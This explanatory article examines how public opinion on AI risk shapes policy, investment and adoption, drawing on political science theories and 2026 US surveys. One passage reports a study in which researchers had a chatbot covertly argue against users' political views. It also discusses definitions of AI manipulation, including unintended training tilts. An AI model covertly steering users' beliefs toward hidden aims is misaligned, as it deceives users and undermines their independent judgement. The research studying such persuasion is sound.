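# Public opinion about AI risk and governance: how it affects policy, investment and adoption, and how it can be manipulated

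## What counts as public opinion and as manipulation

Public opinion is the distribution of beliefs and preferences in a population, which researchers usually estimate with surveys. Opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) covers how dangerous people think the technology is, who they think should control it, and what they would accept in their own workplaces and towns. It matters because governments answer to voters, investors avoid projects that opponents may block, and a product that people distrust may not sell. Companies, campaigners and governments therefore try to shift it, sometimes openly and sometimes in ways people do not notice.

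### Belief, preference, salience and behaviour

Headlines about polls often conflate four things, even though knowing one of them about a person may not tell you the others. Suppose Ruth, a bookkeeper in Ohio, thinks AI will probably do more harm than good, which is a belief about risk. She wants the government to test powerful AI systems before companies may sell them, which is a policy preference. When she votes, she thinks about rent and groceries, so AI has low salience for her. Salience is how much weight people give an issue, especially when they vote, whichever side they take. She also uses a chatbot every working day to fix her spreadsheets, which is behaviour.

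Ruth is not being inconsistent, because if the danger is to society at large, her giving up the chatbot would do almost nothing about it. On average, though, people's beliefs, preferences and behaviour are somewhat correlated. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people who saw more risk in AI were also more hesitant to adopt it and more supportive of strict rules. Many people could still be like Ruth despite that correlation, and surveys are not well placed to find them. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of questions in a database of surveys from 2014 to 2023 ask what people know or think about AI, rather than how they feel or what they do.

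Political scientists write salience as a number. *On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien 2003) sets out the standard model, in which a voter multiplies her distance from a candidate on each issue by the weight she gives that issue, then adds up the results. The weights sum to one, and she votes for the candidate with the smallest total. Suppose candidate A is 8 steps from Ruth on AI and 1 step from her on living costs, while candidate B agrees with her completely on AI but is 3 steps away on living costs. If Ruth gives AI a weight of 0.05, A's total is 0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.35 and B's is 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, so she votes for A despite their disagreement on AI. If the weight rises above 0.2, she votes for B, even though her position on both issues is the same as before.

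The weight people give an issue is hard to measure. Pollsters usually ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, but Wlezien objects that the answers mix how much people care about an issue with how far they are from getting what they want on it. If the government adopted the testing rule that Ruth favours, she would have no reason to call AI a problem, yet she might still punish a politician who repealed the rule. The share of people who name AI can also rise because inflation has fallen and they need something else to name. Asking about the most important "issue" instead hardly helps. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found that the answers to the two questions were strikingly similar, and concluded that an effective measure "remains elusive". So even if AI ranks low in such a poll, politicians may not be able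 to ignore it safely.

### Three routes from belief to decision

Voters put pressure on governments through elections, referendums, polls, protests, and comments on proposed agency rules. Policy responsiveness is the degree to which a change in public preferences leads to a matching change in policy. Some clear examples of public pressure involve other technologies. Zhang (2021), in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, cites the referendums in which Austrians (1978) and Italians (2011) voted to ban nuclear power and the Swiss (2017) voted to phase it out. In 2020, hundreds of British students protested outside the Department for Education against an algorithm that had predicted their exam grades, and officials discarded the grades.

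If Ruth supports AI regulation but gives it a weight of only 0.05 when deciding how to vote, a poll on the issue counts her as a full supporter even though her support barely affects her vote. Money can also change what a politician expects from voters. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate its spending with a candidate's campaign. A legislator who expects a super PAC to spend against her may change her position before any of her constituents change theirs.

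Opponents and customers put pressure on investors, and the signals are refused permits, lawsuits, delays and cancelled orders. A data center is a building full of computers that train or run AI and other online services. It needs land, electricity and official approval, so residents who oppose one can make it more expensive or stop it. They may also win a moratorium, which here usually means a temporary ban on approving new data centers. Investors don't need to know national opinion, because a few hundred determined people at a county hearing can matter more to a project than a national majority that stays at home. Since officials grant the permits, this route also runs partly through government, but investors can react to the risk of a refusal long before any law changes.

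The third route is adoption. People and organisations decide whether to use the technology, and their decisions show up in sales, subscriptions and hours of use. European consumers who regarded genetically modified food as risky have been reluctant to eat it, as Zhang notes, and campaigners have urged shoppers not to buy Amazon's Ring home cameras for the sake of privacy. Ruth uses a chatbot despite her fears, so anyone who judged her opinion by the company's usage figures would take her for a satisfied customer with no fears.

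### Persuasion and framing

*A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman, 2022) follows the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe in defining persuasion as intentionally changing what people think or feel by communicating with them, while they keep some freedom to resist. This excludes threats and accidents, such as a film that makes its audience afraid of robots when the director only wanted to sell tickets. The definition doesn't require the persuader to be truthful or open. Persuasion is overt if its target can recognise it as an attempt to change their view, and covert if it hides its source, its aim or the fact that it is happening.

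Framing means presenting the same matter so that one consideration, such as jobs or electricity bills, dominates the judgement. The arithmetic is similar to that of salience, but the weights apply to the attributes of a single issue. Druckman describes an attitude as the weighted sum of a person's ratings of those attributes. Say a resident rates a proposed data center at +4 for jobs and −3 for its effect on bills. With equal weights, her attitude is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3 = +0.5, mildly in favour. After a month of news about electricity prices, she has learned nothing new about the project and her ratings are the same, but the weights are now 0.3 and 0.7. Her attitude is then 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.9, so she opposes the project.

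People disagree about whether deliberate framing is fair. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. Defenders of deliberate framing argue that the surgeon has to present the figure somehow, so choosing the more helpful way can't be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers this with an analogy. Passengers on a packed subway car inevitably bump into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, someone who has to use some frame can still choose one in bad faith.

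### When influence becomes manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Most proposals in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fall roughly into three groups, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. An influential version of the first, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, equates manipulation with hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. But many people would also call it manipulation when a teenager nags for a new phone, although the teenager hides nothing and tricks nobody. Defining manipulation as pressure covers the teenager but not Iago, who ruins Othello with friendly advice and false hints. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen has concluded that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will cover all the cases.

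For campaigns aimed at large publics, it is enough to define manipulation more narrowly, as influence that works by concealment, deception or bypassing a person's judgement, whether or not the content is true. This definition excludes a teenager's nagging. That is a drawback, but probably a small one for politics, since nagging works best on people who cannot walk away.

Suppose a developer pays for a leaflet in favour of a data center and signs it "Neighbors for Growth". Every figure in it is correct. The leaflet is still manipulative if residents believe it because they trust neighbours more than a company with money at stake, since it then works by concealing who paid for it. An engineer who publishes accurate safety data anonymously for fear of losing a job is not manipulating readers, because the data would be just as persuasive with a name on them.

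The developer's leaflet is a small example of astroturfing, which is organised or paid advocacy made to look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) studies a campaign by South Korea's intelligence service and defines political astroturfing as a centrally coordinated disinformation campaign whose participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently. Coordination is not deceptive in itself. A trade union that sends its members a template letter is coordinating them, but they are real people who can refuse to sign. Astroturfing misrepresents how many independent people hold a view, even if everything they post is true. The wider term "influence operation" covers any coordinated activity that uses hidden or false identities to affect a public debate.

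If an advocacy group announces under its own name that a data center will empty the town's reservoir, knowing from the plans that this is untrue, it is engaging in overt persuasion, because residents can see who is speaking and what the group wants. It is also manipulating them, because the message works by deception. In one respect this open lie is easier to deal with than the honest-looking leaflet, since the town knows whose claims to check. If the group had simply misread the plans, it would have made a false claim in good faith, which is not manipulation. This distinction matters for arguments about AI's dangers, which rest largely on forecasts that nobody can yet check. Someone who sincerely predicts a catastrophe, or sincerely predicts none, may be badly wrong without manipulating anyone.

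The hardest case is an assistant that stresses one side unasked. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They instructed a chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever a conversation about something like jobs or the economy offered a natural opening. The users could read every word, and the arguments may well have been sound, but the aim was hidden. That fits the definition of AI manipulation in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which is covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective the user cannot see. If the chatbot had disclosed its instructions at the start of each conversation, the same arguments would have been overt persuasion.

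An assistant may also lean to one side without being instructed to, because of how its makers trained it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes looking at incentives, intent, covertness and harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on the European Union's AI law, counts a system as having intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, so it need not have a humanlike mind. A systematic pattern that serves a goal would then count as manipulation, but a random tilt would not. The same paper treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation that sometimes misleads. An unintended tilt seems to be such a case, because users do not notice it but nobody is steering them. It could still move their opinions just as far as manipulation would, so whether it counts as manipulation is only a partial guide to its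 effect on public debate.

### Real opinion and perceived opinion

These cases all concern what citizens think, but a campaign can also change what decision makers believe citizens think, without changing any citizen's mind. Imagine that 60% of a state's voters support a bill on AI safety and 40% oppose it. A legislator's office then receives eight thousand letters, nearly all against the bill, which one firm wrote with software. Public opinion hasn't changed, but the legislator has no easy way of knowing that and concludes that most voters strongly oppose the bill. In a state with five million voters, shifting real opinion by one percentage point means changing fifty thousand minds, so deceiving a few offices may well be cheaper. This kind of campaign directly deceives officials, and it also needs a different remedy. Fact-checking the letters would do little good, but the scheme would be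 exposed at once if someone checked whether the people who supposedly signed them exist.

Decision makers can also misjudge public opinion when no one is manipulating it. Survey results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing, as Dreksler and colleagues stress, and a badly phrased question can mislead a minister as much as a forged letter can. They also point to climate research that compares actual support for action with perceived support, and suggest similar work on AI. Citizens can misjudge opinion too, and those who wrongly believe that few others share their view may see no point in acting on it.

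### How to read the size of an effect

Persuasion experiments report their results in a few standard units, and an invented example shows how they relate. Researchers randomly assign 1,000 of 2,000 people to receive a video that argues for AI regulation. Afterwards, everyone rates regulation from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly for). The average rating is 3.15 among those assigned the video and 3.00 among the rest, and 46% of the first group support regulation, compared with 42% of the second.

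An increase from 42% to 46% is 4 percentage points, or nearly 10 percent of the original figure. The gap on the scale is 0.15 points, which can't be compared directly with a result from a seven-point scale. Researchers therefore divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 1.25 points, the effect is 0.15 ÷ 1.25 = 0.12 standard deviations, which they can compare with results from other studies.

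Now suppose that only 600 of the 1,000 opened the video. Exposure, the share of the target group that sees the message, is then 60%. The 0.12 is an intent-to-treat effect, the average over everyone assigned to the video, including the 400 who never saw it. If the unopened video did nothing, the 600 viewers must have moved by an average of 0.12 ÷ 0.6 = 0.20 standard deviations. Comparing viewers directly with non-viewers would be the wrong way to find that number, because people who open a political video probably differed from the others to begin with.

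In the chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues, the topic came up at least once for 60% of the users assigned to the covert version. The average effect across everyone assigned to that version (the intent-to-treat effect) was 0.034 standard deviations. Assignment raised the share of users who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points, and dividing the average effect by that increase gives about 0.068 for the users it reached. A single openly persuasive conversation had an effect of 0.36.

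When the researchers treated one of their questions as a yes-or-no vote, the covert version shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21, so standard deviations do not convert to percentage points at a fixed rate. A shift in the average answer changes votes only if it moves people from one side to the other, which depends on how many were already close to switching. The 1-point estimate is also imprecise, since the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

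## Theories of when governments follow public opinion

A campaign that shifts public opinion changes the law only if officials respond, and political scientists disagree about how often they do. Some find that policy usually moves with opinion. Others find that organised business gets its way when few voters are paying attention, or that only the well-off have much influence. Most of the evidence is from the United States, as Wlezien and Soroka noted in a paper that looked for similar patterns in other countries.

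### Policy that moves with opinion

The simplest test is to find cases where public support for a policy rose or fell, and check whether policy moved the same way. Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, did this for the United States from 1935 to 1979 and found that opinion and policy often moved together, especially when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, doubt that ordinary voters cause much of this agreement, but still put its rate in such research at about two-thirds. Policies that changed at random would match the shift in opinion about half the time, so the connection is real but loose.

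The usual explanation is that politicians fear losing elections. A legislator who defies a majority gives her opponent an issue to campaign on, though the threat is small if most voters give that issue little weight. A 2003 review of published studies fits this explanation. It concluded that opinion has a substantial effect on policy, that salience strengthens the effect, and that the effect remains strong after accounting for interest groups and elites.

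Most of this research starts from survey questions, though, and pollsters tend to ask about matters already in the news. *Democracy's Denominator* instead examined hundreds of issues on the national policy agenda between 1947 and 2000, and found little or no relationship between opinion and outcomes across the whole range. Pollsters ask about AI often, even though voters may give it little weight, so a researcher who picked AI policies from a list of poll questions could easily overestimate how much attention politicians give them.

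Governments can also respond to opinion without doing what the majority wants. Political scientists often model the relationship as a straight line, policy = α + β × preferences, plus an error term. The slope β is responsiveness, and the constant α reflects how much policy the government makes regardless of support. Among the 1,779 proposals Gilens and Page examined, changes favored by a narrow majority were adopted about 30% of the time, and changes favored by 80% were adopted about 43% of the time. More support helped, so β is positive, but α is so low that even changes with 80% support were more likely to fail than succeed. Gilens and Page attribute this to obstacles in the American system, such as the separation of powers and the two chambers of Congress. The political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found in 2012 that policy in the US states matched the majority's view only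 half the time, though more often on salient issues.

### The thermostat

Many polls ask whether the government should do more or less about something, so the answers depend on what it is already doing. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, built a model on this point:

R = P* − P

P* is the level of policy the public wants, and P is the level in force. Polls measure the relative preference, R, which is the public's demand for more or less policy than is in force. The public behaves like a thermostat, demanding more policy when P is below P* and stopping once P reaches P*.

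On a scale from 0 (no AI rules) to 100 (a complete ban), the typical voter might want 60 while the rules in force are at 20. R is then 60 − 20 = 40, a strong demand for more rules. If the legislature passes a law requiring companies to test powerful systems before release, and this raises the rules to 45, R falls to 15. Voters still want 60, but a newspaper that compares polls from before and after the law may well report that they are losing interest in regulating AI. If an accident then raises what voters want to 75, R rises to 30. If the legislature had instead raised the rules to 70 while voters still wanted 60, R would be −10 and voters would want fewer rules.

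Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about federal spending from 1977 to 1991. He measured R as the percentage of people who thought the government spent too little minus the percentage who thought it spent too much. P* can't be observed directly, so for defence he used the public's dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in. With that held constant, a 1% rise in defence appropriations went with a 2.7-point drop in net support for more defence spending. Fifteen years is a small sample, but the result held when he left out the two years with the largest increases. For social programmes the drop was only 0.18 points, and people generally reacted to total social spending rather than to spending on individual programmes such as education. The model worked less well for crime, foreign aid and space.

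Wlezien's explanation is that people can react only to decisions they hear about. The Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) reports that he and Stuart Soroka later found that television and newspaper coverage gives a good signal of where national policy is heading, and that the public as a whole responds to it, not only the best-informed people. Defence budgets get plenty of coverage, but a technical standard for testing AI systems might get almost none. Voters would then go on demanding rules they already have. A heavily publicised law with few practical effects could cause the opposite mistake, leading voters to believe that P had risen.

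The model describes how voters react to policy, but politicians may ignore those reactions. Wlezien points out that public demand for spending moved in a conservative direction through the 1970s and a liberal one through the 1980s. If politicians had followed public demand closely, their decisions would have quickly cancelled these long swings, so he concludes that policy only partly reflects what the public wants.

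### Quiet politics

Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, studied the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan, which voters mostly ignore. These rules affect who can buy a company against its managers' wishes, so they matter a great deal to managers and eventually to all employees. Managers usually got the rules they wanted. Culpepper sums up the finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

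Culpepper argues that parties have little reason to fight the managers, because a politician who tried would have to master a technical subject, argue with people who know it better, and expect few votes in return. Legislators tend to defer to the managers or hand the question to a committee of experts, many of whom work for the companies. In the Netherlands, managers dominated one such committee and kept their protection against hostile takeovers. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of Culpepper's book, explains that this outcome was a success for the managers, although the committee looked like a failure to outsiders. In this account, lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators matter more than campaign donations. AI companies are likely to have both when the question is how to test a system that only they fully understand.

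Once the public pays attention to an issue, companies' expertise and access count for less. Culpepper (2021) recounts in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* how Swiss business was largely united against popular initiatives on immigration and executive pay, and lost. But companies can also win when the public is paying attention. When Swiss campaigners proposed an inheritance tax, business associations said it would kill small and medium-sized firms, and the press took up the argument, which helped turn opinion against the tax. Governments also depend on companies for investment, even when an issue is hotly debated. Ireland, for example, kept its bargains with American technology firms through decades of political turmoil.

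Culpepper adds that voters can influence a government only when it thinks they are paying attention. A campaign to mislead officials about public opinion could therefore misrepresent how much voters care, as well as which side they take.

### Elite dominance and its critics

Gilens and Page are more pessimistic than Culpepper. They argue that average Americans have little or no independent influence even on issues that pollsters chose to ask about. They used survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in federal policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th income percentiles, counted the powerful interest groups on each side, and checked whether the change happened within four years.

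Each of the three measures predicted policy on its own. Gilens and Page then put them into one regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant. The coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the coefficient was still 0.76 for affluent citizens and 0.56 for interest groups. If the other groups were neutral, a proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens supported it, but the chance rose from 18% to 45% as support among the affluent rose from one in five to four in five. The three measures together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

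Ordinary people still often got what they wanted, because affluent people tended to want the same things. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence". The overlap is also the main weakness of their study, because when two groups nearly always agree, few cases can show which one officials are following. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argued that the regression tends to underestimate the influence of people in the middle. According to Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*, Alexander Branham, who worked with Soroka and Wlezien, found that the middle class and the rich very rarely disagree, and that when they do "it's basically a coin flip" who wins. Even equal odds would give each rich person more influence than each middle-class person, because there are far fewer rich people.

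Two groups can also differ in how strongly they support each bill and still rank the bills the same way. Suppose 80% of affluent people and 65% of middle-income people support one bill, while 40% and 25% support another. A government that passed only the first would please both groups. Enns found in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that even where the two groups' preferences diverged, policy ended up about where it would have been if officials had represented middle-income people and ignored the affluent.

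Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, criticises a method that Gilens used in earlier work. To separate the influence of the rich from that of the poor, Gilens kept only the proposals on which the two groups' support differed by more than ten points. Adoption of these proposals seemed to follow the preferences of the rich and hardly those of the poor. Enns argues that this is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears or reverses in the combined data. Four invented bills show how this works.

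| Bill | Support among the affluent | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 45% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| D | 60% | 80% | 30% |

Bills A and B are more popular with the affluent, and C and D with the poor. Within each pair, ten more points of support among the poor go with a chance of adoption five points higher. But a single line through all four bills rises only about one point for every ten points of support among the poor, and nearly six for every ten among the affluent. The line for the poor is flatter because A and B, which they like less, happen to start with a better chance of adoption.

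These bills don't show that the poor have any influence, though. Support rises by the same 30 points in both groups from A to B, and again from C to D, so neither comparison can show whom officials are following. The statistician Andrew Gelman put a related objection to Enns in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026). Enns's paper says that proposals are more likely to become law when the affluent want them more than other groups do, and Gelman thought this sounded close to what most people had taken from Gilens.

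Enns replied that officials can't simply be following the affluent, because the pattern holds even among proposals with the same level of affluent support. In the example, the line through A and B gives a bill with 60% affluent support a 35% chance of passing, but D has only a 30% chance, although the poor like it more. He thinks something else must explain the difference, since officials have no data on gaps in support between income groups and no obvious reason to act on them. He also accepts that Gilens's data cannot show whether officials respond more to one income group than to another.

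The claim that average citizens have no influence looks too strong. Enns finds that policy follows the preferences of the general public even after he accounts for interest groups. The evidence for a bias towards the status quo still holds, because it doesn't depend on separating the preferences of rich and poor. The evidence that organised groups have influence also seems fairly secure, and they mostly use it to block change. On proposals where at least one group took a side, most groups opposed the change in 55% of cases and favoured it in 36%.

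Neither side can say much about the very rich. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, and Enns compares such a family to two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Gilens and Page expect the very rich to have more influence than their estimates show, which is plausible, but their data contain no direct measure of it. This gap is serious for AI policy, where a few billionaires and super PACs may matter more than the whole top tenth of earners. Who gets their way may also depend on which party is in office. Grossmann's *Which groups win policy under each party?* discusses newer research in which different groups succeed under Democrats and Republicans, a difference that an average over two decades could hide.

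### When leaders shape opinion

Opinion and policy can also match because leaders persuaded the public, which is known as reverse causation. For example, a senator who wants a law on AI testing might spend a year giving speeches about it. If support rises from 45% to 60% and the bill then passes, a researcher who looks only at the dates may credit the voters with a law that was the senator's idea. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion affects policy more than policy affects opinion, but their comparison would miss this case because the senator changed opinion before there was any new policy. In later work with Glenn Dempsey, they found that news commentators, experts and popular presidents can shift what the public wants.

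Wlezien suspects that people are more likely to take their cue from the party in power when they know little about the policy itself, as is probably the case with AI regulation. Gilens and Page add that if elites shape what ordinary people want, this could help explain why elites and ordinary people agree so often. It would not explain why they found that average citizens have so little influence, since successful persuasion would make the public look more powerful than it is.

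This problem affects the thermostat results less. If leaders had been persuading the public to support their budgets, support for more spending should have risen along with spending, but Wlezien found that it fell.

### Predictions for a popular rule that few voters weigh

Suppose three-quarters of voters support mandatory testing of powerful AI systems, almost none would change their vote over it, and AI companies oppose it. The four theories predict different outcomes.

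| Account | While salience is low | If salience rises and support stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (Page and Shapiro) | A weak pull towards the majority, with frequent inaction | Adoption becomes more likely |
| Thermostat (Wlezien) | Demand for more rules continues, even after a law that few people hear about | Demand falls after a well-publicised law and rises after a repeal |
| Quiet politics (Culpepper) | Companies block the rule or shape its details | Companies lose influence, or take the fight to the media |
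| Elite dominance (Gilens and Page) | The outcome follows affluent people and organised groups | Little changes unless those groups change their minds |

If a popular AI bill fails with little public attention, its failure is weak evidence for any one theory, because responsiveness, quiet politics and elite dominance all allow for that outcome. Fewer than half of the proposals with 80% support in Gilens and Page's data were adopted within four years, and most of those proposals concerned fairly salient issues. Passage wouldn't settle which theory is right either, since affluent voters may also have wanted the bill, or AI companies may have drafted it.

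A sudden rise in salience while support stays level would be more informative. If legislators then adopted strict rules that companies and affluent voters still opposed, that would be hard to reconcile with elite dominance. Responsiveness and quiet politics both predict this outcome, but they differ on what happens after the law passes. Few people will follow the drafting of technical standards even when AI is in the news every day, so Culpepper's account implies that companies could fail to stop the law and still get regulators to define a test the way they want.

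## What surveys find about AI's dangers and who should control it

Surveys in 2026, all taken before the November midterm elections, repeatedly found that most Americans think AI is bad for society and want the government to regulate it more, but few give it nearly as much priority as the cost of living. Support for particular rules is less settled, and some of the largest majorities shrink or disappear when people are given one more option.

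### How dangerous people think AI is

In October 2026, 57% of adults told ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos that AI is bad for society, and 42% said it is good. They split 50% to 49% on whether it is good for them personally. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 73% saw a "high risk" of secure computer systems being hacked as AI grows, the largest share for any danger listed. The loss of many jobs came second at 65%, and a third of adults rated human extinction a high risk.

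In a survey of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June, a similar share, 27%, thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The two results aren't directly comparable, since someone could call a 5% chance of extinction a high risk without thinking extinction likely.

People seem less pessimistic about AI when they can choose a middle answer. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. In the second, of 1,320 adults from 16 June to 19 July, 39% expected AI's impact on the country over ten years to be negative, 18% expected it to be positive, and 35% chose "equal", an option that ABC's respondents apparently didn't have. Across 13 areas of life, medical research was the only one where more people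 expected benefit (57%) than harm (16%). Privacy ranked last, with 6% expecting benefit and 69% expecting harm.

People's views of AI also depend on whether they are thinking about individuals or society. In 2025, Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, while the Pew Research Center found five times as many people mainly concerned about AI as mainly excited. In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the newsletter Second Raven tried to explain the difference. It asked 500 adults the Ipsos question, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking about. Among those who had thought only about effects on individuals, 62% saw more benefits and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered society, 31% saw more benefits and 39% disagreed.

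Second Raven predicts that opinion of AI will become more negative as more people think about society. That may be right, but the respondents chose how to think about the question, so people who already disliked AI may have been more likely to bring up society.

### Companies, states, Washington or the world

About two-thirds to three-quarters of Americans say the government does not regulate AI enough. The figure was 68% in Annenberg's summer survey and 74% in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports 76% in an October survey of 2,980 people for the University of Southern California. Even among people who use AI every day, 73% said the government does too little.

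Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June who should generally prevail when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. Of those surveyed, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% weren't sure.

A Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May seems to conflict with this, but voters could assign responsibility to the technology industry, the federal government and the states all at once. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 54% gave the industry "a great deal" of responsibility for the issue, compared with 51% for the federal government and 39% for the states. Someone can hold a company responsible for making a safe product and still want an official to be able to overrule it.

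Annenberg's spring survey of 1,330 adults (17 February to 20 March) found that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI, 15% preferred the states and 33% were not sure. A lobbyist would be wrong to cite this as support for preemption, meaning a federal law that stops states from making their own AI rules, because people can want Washington to lead without wanting states to stop regulating in the meantime. In June, the AI Policy Institute, which polls on the risks of advanced AI, asked 1,007 likely voters about three arrangements. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 50% would let states regulate until Congress acts, 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely and 16% would bar states from regulating.

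Americans are more divided over international rules. In the Fox poll, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently. The AI Policy Institute found 55% in favour of coordinating with allies on standards and 26% against, but respondents to that question could say they weren't sure.

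Voters who want government control don't have much faith in the politicians who would exercise it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. On AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

### Which beliefs go with which rules

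Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each country. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between proposed AI rules whose features varied at random. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. For example, a person might choose between a national safety rule written by firms and an international innovation rule written by governments. Each person made nine such choices, on AI in workplaces, policing and warfare.

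People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. This 12-point gap was roughly four times the gap on either of the other two features. It understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time.

That is still well below the Fox poll, where 80% put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation and 19% did the reverse. Most of the people in the seven-country study weren't American, and they had to weigh safety against the other two features. The main analysis also included people who failed an attention check, and random answers pull the result towards an even split.

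| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | Safety, but not statistically significant | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
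| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

Support for regulating AI was strong in every country, and highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Chinese respondents want regulation about as much as British ones do, but they want it from their own government and don't clearly rank safety above innovation. These were quota samples from an online panel, so they may miss people who are rarely online, which is probably a bigger problem in India than in Germany.

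Respondents who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally more strongly preferred safety over innovation. Those who favoured international cooperation even if it meant giving up some sovereignty were more likely to choose international rules. Left–right ideology predicted neither support for regulation nor the choice between governments and firms. People with high incomes, university degrees and professional jobs put less weight on safety than others. If policy follows the preferences of the affluent, as Gilens and Page argue, this difference would shift it towards innovation.

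European data show a similar link between fear of losing control and demand for stricter rules. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) estimates, using a model of survey answers, that 60% of people who find the EU's regulation too lax strongly agree that AI is uncontrollable, compared with 29% of those who find it appropriate. Neither study can show which belief came first, and a general distrust of technology might explain both.

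An experiment gives better evidence that beliefs can change support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect and less supportive of regulation.

### How much AI matters beside prices and jobs

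Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asks Americans to name their priorities for the president and Congress. Boudreau (2026) reports in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* that 16% named AI in September 2026, up from 7% in December. But 60% named inflation and the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 38% health care.

In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. Nearly everyone who thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct left it out, and they made up a quarter of all voters. They may doubt that a politician could do anything about extinction, or expect it to come much later than problems such as paying the rent.

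Fox found that 77% of voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. This is compatible with the low rankings, because people can call any number of problems urgent if they don't have to choose between them. The rankings are therefore the better guide to salience.

The rankings may still understate how much AI matters to voters. Someone who fears AI will take her job might tick "jobs and the economy", and someone who blames a data center for his electricity bill might tick "cost of living". A candidate who connected AI to either problem could reach far more than 16% of voters. Jain also warns that opinion can move quickly once a danger becomes real, as it did against Republicans after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade.

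### What has changed since 2021

Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest series. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by the summer of 2023, in the first months after ChatGPT's release, and was 52% again in June 2026.

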